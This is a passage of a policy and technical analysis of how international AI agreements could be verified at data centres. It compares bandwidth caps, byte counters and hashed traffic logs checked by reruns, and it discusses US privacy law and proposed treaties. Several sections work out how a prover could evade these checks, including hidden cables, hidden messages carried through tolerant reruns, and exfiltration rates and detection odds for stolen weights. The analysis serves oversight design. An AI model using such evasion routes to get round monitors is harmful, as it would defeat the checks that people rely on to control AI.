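For now, confidential computing mainly stops cloud providers from reading their customers' data. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) reviews the policies of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All three offer encryption and confidential computing, and Amazon and Microsoft explicitly let customers keep their own keys. Lu found no public sign that the companies examine the details of the models their customers train. A cloud company acting as prover might therefore need its customers' cooperation to get readable originals for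 an evaluation environment.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers' training runs for large models that could assist cyberattacks. The reports would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, but no prompts or weights. The Trump administration later revoked the 2023 executive order on AI that had called for the reports.

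Byte counts would give a cloud company little new information about its customers, but a rival state would learn much more from them, especially about developers that own their data centres and have no outside provider.

### How US law treats metrics and content

Lu considers what would happen if the US government required cloud companies to monitor their customers. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and courts ask whether the government intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that expectation for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the phone numbers a person had dialled, which the phone company recorded for its own business purposes. The Court distinguished these numbers from the contents of calls. Lower courts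 have treated IP addresses and the addresses on emails similarly.

Lu argues by analogy that the amount of compute a customer buys and the logs of its use are probably unprotected, while encrypted content probably is protected. The argument about content is easier to dispute. Lu compares encrypting data to locking it in a container, but the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like translating text into another language and so doesn't create a right to privacy. When Lu wrote, courts had not settled the question for data in the cloud.

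A later ruling strengthens the case for protecting content. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police carried out a search when they obtained a suspect's phone location history from Google. The Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine, comparing location history to emails and documents, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. It also rejected the argument that a short period of location data is too little to count. The 6–3 decision doesn't ban police from obtaining such records (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*).

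*Chatrie* also makes it harder to separate content from metadata. A location history contains no conversation, but the Court protected it partly because it reveals so much about a person's life. Packet records that reveal whether someone asked a chatbot about an illness might deserve similar protection, though the case did not concern network traffic. A 15-second traffic total for thousands of customers is much closer to a phone company's business records.

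The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so who does the monitoring and why also matters. A company is generally free to search its own servers for its own reasons, but if the law requires the search, the company may count as an agent of the government. Lu therefore sees less risk in requiring providers to report what they already know than in requiring them to look for more. By this reasoning, a law requiring content taps would be easier to challenge than one requiring monthly usage totals. Hashing the content would limit what the government learned, but opening the originals for evaluation could still count as a search.

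Companies could also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts generally allow laws that make businesses disclose factual, uncontroversial information if the burden is not excessive. Lu expects usage figures to meet this test. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously might not meet it, because such judgments are partly opinion. Lu argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. The FBI's 2016 demand that Apple unlock an iPhone raised this question, but the FBI found another way into the phone before the courts resolved it.

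Lu recommends limiting mandatory reports to objective usage metrics and developing technology that can prove compliance without exposing the underlying data. But Lu acknowledges that regulators may learn little about how dangerous a model is from the metrics that are easiest to collect lawfully.

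## Which rules each kind of observation can check

How much a prover has to expose depends on the rule. A ban on large training runs limits the quantity of computation, which conventional training methods can't conceal from a byte counter. Whether someone has broken a ban on designing weapons with AI depends on what particular prompts mean. Any check on traffic assumes that the verifier knows where the data centre is and has untampered equipment covering every cable that crosses the boundary, and checking most rules requires further assumptions.

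### No large pretraining run

A bandwidth cap works best against conventional pretraining across nodes. At 1 MB per second, a node could send only 23 full sets of gradients in a year for a 671-billion-parameter model, so a verifier who trusts the limiter can rule out such a run without reading any data. The verifier must also assume that the run is too big for a single node and that no known method communicates little enough to fit under the cap. The second assumption gets weaker every year as compression improves. A byte count without a cap supports the same conclusion, but only afterwards and only if the prover could not falsify the counter.

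Many agreements would allow some training up to a limit on the number of operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For Covenant-72B, the model that participants trained over the internet, this gives:

6 × 72 × 10⁹ parameters × 1.1 × 10¹² tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

A limit of 10²⁴ would permit that run but not the same run on 2.5 trillion tokens. A verifier might work out the size of each update and the number of exchanges from byte counts, but not how many tokens the accelerators processed between exchanges. A log of the storage links, which carry the training data and checkpoints, could supply that number, and rerunning parts of the job would test it. A cap therefore suits a rule that bans all training across nodes, but checking a numerical limit requires traffic content.

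### No further training of an existing model

Post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, usually takes much less computation than pretraining and can often run inside one node. By the earlier estimate, a 72-GPU Nvidia rack takes six months to perform 10²⁴ operations, so it could perform 10²³ in about 18 days without sending any gradients outside the rack.

A cap on the rack's outbound bandwidth would only slow the spread of a retrained model. At 1 MB per second, copying out a retrained 671-billion-parameter model would take 15.5 days, but copying out a compact LoRA update would take an hour and a half. The rack could also serve the retrained model directly.

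The log can reveal retraining once the retrained model starts answering customers. If the verifier recomputes those answers with the declared weights, the results should no longer match the log. The DiFR method needed only a few hundred tokens to detect weights compressed to 4 bits, and further training that meaningfully changed a model's abilities should probably change its answers at least as much. But if the prover trains the model and then leaves it unused, the log contains no trace of the training. To detect the training itself, the verifier would need power sensors, GPU telemetry or regular memory wipes.

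### Only declared models

Byte counts are almost useless for identifying which model is answering, but slightly more useful while a model loads. If a node's declared model takes up 140 GB but the node took in 1.3 TB, the verifier has a reason to ask questions. An undeclared model the same size as the declared one would raise no suspicion.

With a content log, the verifier can compare the hash of each model file on the storage links with a list of permitted models. It can also rerun a random sample of answers at the edge of the site. Neither check requires judgement, because a model is either on the list or not. However, the prover has to supply the weights to the evaluation environment, and every answer has to pass a tap.

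### No forbidden uses

To check what people use a model for, a person or a program has to read the text. Random sampling works poorly for this because a few harmful requests may matter a great deal. Suppose one request in a million breaks the rule. Cankaya's reference site handles 17 billion requests a day, so 17,000 of them would be forbidden, but 3,200 random checks would have only a 0.3% chance of including one. A 95% chance would take about three million checks.

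The verifier could instead have software in the evaluation environment screen every record without rerunning the work. False alarms would then be the main problem. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000 would produce 1.7 million false alarms a day. Judging many of these cases would require context, since a question about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider it much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They note that many AI companies already monitor their services, for example to detect attempts to make biological weapons. They are unsure how comprehensive this monitoring is.

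### No undeclared work

A prover might leave some jobs out of its records. An independent byte counter makes this easy to test for, because the lengths of all the records should add up to the number of bytes that crossed the link. If the counter shows 60 GB for a day and the records add up to 55 GB, the prover must account for the missing 5 GB. The test works only if the prover can't adjust the counter to match the records.

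Neither the counter nor the log helps with hidden work whose results never leave the boundary, so the verifier would also need compute accounting.

An edge log can still make hidden work less worthwhile by limiting how much of its output leaves the site. As a benchmark, Cankaya imagines a prover that secretly exports 0.1% of the output of a 100,000-GPU site, which would take 1.6 to 3.2 megabits per second even as bare tokens. The verifier aims to keep any undetected data flow below that rate, but it is uncertain whether current methods of rerunning answers can do so.

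### Weights stay inside

A rule that weights must stay inside a site protects the prover against thieves and the verifier against a prover who wants to copy a restricted model to a hidden data centre. In both cases, copying takes at least as long as the file size divided by the rate at which data can leave the site.

Take a model file of 1 TB, or 8 × 10¹² bits. By Cankaya's estimate, a 200,000-GPU site that is fully occupied with serving customers sends about 600 gigabits per second. This is a minimum for full use, not a measurement of a real site. At that rate, copying the file takes:

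8 × 10¹² bits ÷ (600 × 10⁹ bits per second) ≈ 13 seconds

A bandwidth cap at the site's edge has to leave room for ordinary traffic, so it can't protect the weights. Even without the bulky wrappers around each token, sending 2,000 two-byte tokens per GPU per second would take 6.4 gigabits per second, which is enough to send the 1 TB weights file in 21 minutes. Tight caps on individual nodes don't protect the weights either. The site has about 2,800 nodes of 72 GPUs, and even at 1 megabit per second each, together they could send the file in 48 minutes.

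A content log lets the verifier test whether the outgoing data is what the declared model would have produced. Suppose reruns are exact, so that any substituted answer fails the check. At 16 bits per token, 1 TB takes up 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, or about 1.4% of what this site produces in a day. If the verifier checks 3,200 answers a day, chosen in proportion to their length, the number of substituted answers it should expect to find is:

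3,200 × (5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 3.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 46

A slower theft would not improve the thief's chances. Spreading the copy over a year lowers the risk each day but adds days, so the expected number of failed checks stays at 46. Smaller secrets are harder to protect. For a 10 GB file, the expected number is 0.46, and the thief would escape detection about 63% of the time.

Reruns that tolerate small differences give weaker protection, because they leave room for hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues derive their estimate of this leak from work by Rinberg and colleagues (2025), who tested reruns with a known random seed on the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. With the false-alarm rate set at one in 10,000, less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum amount of information could still get out. The model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 151,936, so a token can carry at most about 17 bits. The leak is therefore:

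0.005 × 17 bits ≈ 0.1 bits per token

For the whole site, this comes to:

0.1 bits × 2,000 tokens per second × 200,000 GPUs = 40 megabits per second

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ (40 × 10⁶ bits per second) = 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days

Checking the answers makes the theft about 15,000 times slower than sending the file at the full 600 gigabits per second, but it would still take only a few days, which is too fast. Cankaya and colleagues call this a worst case because it assumes that the site runs at full capacity and that the attacker controls every answer. An attacker who controlled 1% of the answers would need almost eight months. An attacker who accepted a copy compressed from 16 bits per weight to 4 would need only a quarter of the time.

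The same leak could also carry the output of undeclared work. At 16 bits per token, 40 megabits per second is enough for 2.5 million tokens per second, the output of 1,250 GPUs. That is 0.6% of the site's production, six times the share in Cankaya's benchmark.

Exact reruns would remove the tolerance that causes the leak. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest a way to keep tolerant reruns, though it is still only a proposal. For each token, the accelerators would send the scores of about 50 candidates to a warden, a device that would add a little random noise and choose the token. The noise would be just large enough to mask rounding differences, so a prover could no longer use them to send information. This should add less than 0.02% to the time per token. At 2,000 tokens per second, it would generate about 400 KB per second of extra traffic per GPU. For 200,000 GPUs, that comes to 80 GB per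 second, more than the site's estimated traffic with the outside world, so the wardens would have to sit close to the accelerators.

A small site that doesn't serve the public can rely on a cap on outgoing data. Suppose 500 researchers work with a model and each may take out 1 MB of text a day, roughly 500 pages. The site then sends at most 500 MB a day, so sending 1 TB would take about five and a half years. Enforcing this limit doesn't require reading or storing the text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite a 2025 Anthropic document that includes such limits in the company's ASL-3 security measures, a tier of protections for its more capable models. A company that also serves customers can set a tight limit on its staff and administrative connections, but customers' answers need a much higher limit, so protection there has to come from checking content.

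The table sets out how the two kinds of observation apply to each rule.

| Rule | Byte counts and caps | Hashed logs with random checks | What both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large pretraining run | Strong against conventional training across nodes | Can establish the size of a declared run | Training that fits inside one node |
| No further training | Slow the spread of retrained weights | Can expose a retrained model once it answers customers | A retrained model that the prover keeps in reserve |
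| Only declared models | Give a model's rough size as it loads | Strong, if every answer passes a tap | Models whose output stays inside |
| No forbidden uses | No help | Supply the text, but someone must judge it | Uses whose output stays inside |
| No undeclared work | Can show that records are missing | Restrict how much output can leave unnoticed | Work whose results stay inside |
| Weights stay inside | Strong at a small closed site, useless at a large public one | Strong with exact reruns, much weaker with tolerant ones | Copies that leave on a storage drive |

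### The dispute over coarse checks

Cankaya expects aggregate figures, such as a model's total training computation or the split between training and inference, to be of little use for checking compliance with detailed rules. Cankaya thinks the most interesting rules concern meaning, and these might cover what people use a model for, what data it was trained on, or whether it reasons in text its overseers can read. Verifying an agreement with such rules requires a record of individual jobs.

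Sarbakysh and Moskvin agree that bandwidth limits can't verify fine-grained rules. They defend the limits as a cheap, private and quick way to check one coarse rule. People without technical training can understand a limit, which may help win political support. A company could also adopt a limit voluntarily, and a regulator could later make it compulsory.

Limits are cheap and quick to deploy only as software on the prover's own machines, which the prover can easily falsify. Rival states would need limiters that both sides trust, inspections and a search for extra cables. Taps would need much of the same physical security. The price of equipment is not a strong argument against logging either, since taps at a site's edge would also cost very little. Readiness is a better argument for limits. A limiter can work without a closed evaluation environment, reproducible network traffic or agreement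 on what to hash, and nobody has yet combined all three in a working system for rival states.

### A treaty that restricts training

The agreement Scher and colleagues propose is a good test case because it restricts training but lets operators keep running existing models. A coalition led by the United States and China would monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 GPUs. Anyone planning a training run of more than 10²² operations would need approval, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. For post-training, including any further training of models that predate the agreement, the limit would be 10²³.

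The next table shows how long a small group of accelerators would take to reach each threshold with no outside traffic. The H100 figures use Scher and colleagues' assumption of 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of rated speed, and the rack figures use the earlier assumption of 16-bit arithmetic at 40%.

| Threshold | What it governs | 16 H100s | One 72-GPU rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | Training that needs approval | 7.3 days | Under 2 days |
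| 10²³ operations | Banned post-training | 73 days | 18 days |
| 10²⁴ operations | All banned training | 2 years | 6 months |

A cap on traffic between racks would help to enforce the 10²⁴ limit, at least until algorithms improve. It would do little to enforce the other two limits, because a single rack can exceed both within three weeks. Capping traffic between groups of 16 GPUs instead would delay this, but large models would run inefficiently, or not at all, within a group that small.

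Besides restrictions on bandwidth and latency, the draft allows power measurements, cameras, resident inspectors, declarations of workloads and reruns of declared work. Before an approved run starts, inspectors would examine the code and data to confirm that the developer uses only techniques on an agreed list. Cankaya has this kind of detailed rule in mind.

Two other features of the draft make a cap more useful. The draft would restrict research into distributed training methods that could let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, which could slow progress that may make caps obsolete. It also places few restrictions on inference, so for most nodes the verifier would not need to know which existing model was running or what customers asked it.

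That leniency towards inference reflects Scher and colleagues' judgement in August 2025 that existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence through inference. Models now do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. An agreement signed today might therefore need rules on what models may work on, and a cap can't check those.

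### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a more demanding arrangement, Plan A. In its scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that the United States and China begin with a crude stopgap deal and build up to a mature system based on "total research transparency". To a first approximation, everyone could see the training code, designs and results that any AI researcher can see, and could run the same experiments. Governments would then discuss anything that worried them and perhaps ban it.

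A cap could be part of a stopgap, since the parties would be in a hurry and might accept a blunt rule. It would do little for research transparency, because byte counts can't show that a company ran the code it published, whereas a rerun can. Showing that the company had published all its experiments would be harder. Small experiments fit inside a node, and a company might first see a much better training method work in one of them. The verifier would need a nearly complete account of what the accelerators did, so Plan A supports Cankaya's side of the dispute more than the training treaty does.

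Public research would make some of the checking easier. If a developer's code and designs were already public, rerunning a training job would put fewer secrets at risk, though customers' prompts would still need protection.

Both plans must cover the period before good verification exists. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, and that verification tools would let them be turned back on. The draft by Scher and colleagues similarly requires the operator to switch off AI hardware if the available methods can't give sufficient assurance that it is not doing prohibited work.

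This default strengthens the case for coarse checks. If the data centre would otherwise sit idle, a secure cap combined with inspections might be enough to restart ordinary inference, even though it leaves many questions open. The case would be weaker if the parties feared training inside individual racks, because the cap would not address the danger that led them to switch the machines off.

### A permanent cap with a hashed log

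Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that a limit doesn't get in the way of other verification methods. A combined scheme for the 200,000-GPU site could work like this:

1. A limiter holds each 72-GPU node to 1 MB per second in each direction.
2. A tap on the same cable hashes everything that passes, and the prover keeps the originals.
3. An independent counter measures the bytes, and the verifier compares the total with the records.
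4. When a node needs a new model, the limiter allows a short period of fast incoming traffic. The verifier checks the hash of the incoming file against the list of permitted models.
5. Every day, the verifier picks 3,200 hashes at random, and the closed evaluation environment reruns the work behind them.

The hash check in step 4 would stop a prover from bringing in gradients during the loading period, because the gradients would not match the hash of a permitted model.

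The cap also makes random checks much more powerful. Random checks limit the share of traffic that can be false, so the amount of false data they allow depends on the speed of the link. Suppose a prover tries to pass off training updates as customer traffic and keeps them to 0.1% of the total. On a full 400-gigabit link, 0.1% is 50 MB per second. In the earlier extrapolation for a 671-billion-parameter model, heavily compressed training needed 3.7 MB per second, so the run could easily proceed. Under the cap, 0.1% is 1 KB per second, or about 32 GB a year. One compressed update is about 18 GB, so a node could send fewer than two a year, while a 90-day run that exchanged updates every 500 steps would need about 1,555.

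Concentrating the cheating on a few nodes would not help much. If all nodes used their full allowance and two of them sent nothing but updates, those updates would make up 0.07% of the site's traffic. The verifier would have a 90% chance of catching them on any given day.

Tolerant reruns would weaken this result, but not enough to make the run feasible. A leak of 0.1 bits per 16-bit token is about 0.6% of the traffic. Under the cap, that is roughly 200 GB a year per node, enough for 11 compressed updates.

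Storage would be cheap. If every node sent and received at its limit, the site would exchange 175 petabytes a year. At the price Cankaya and colleagues use, €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, the prover could store all of it for about €3.1 million. A year of the verifier's log would fit on two such drives if each 32-byte hash covered 150 KB of traffic.

The cap and the log each protect against some failures of the other. If a rerun produces an unexplained mismatch, the cap stays in force while the parties investigate, so the verifier has less reason to assume the worst. If someone invents a training method that fits under the cap, its updates still have to appear in the log.

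But a hidden cable would bypass both, and neither would reveal post-training inside a rack. Unless the reruns are exact, the scheme also does little to protect weights at a large public site, because 2,800 nodes at 1 MB per second each could together send a terabyte in six minutes.

The parties could install limiters and begin hashing traffic at the edge of the site before an evaluation environment was ready. The hashes would bind the prover to its records from the first day, and the verifier could check the early hashes later if the prover had kept the original traffic.
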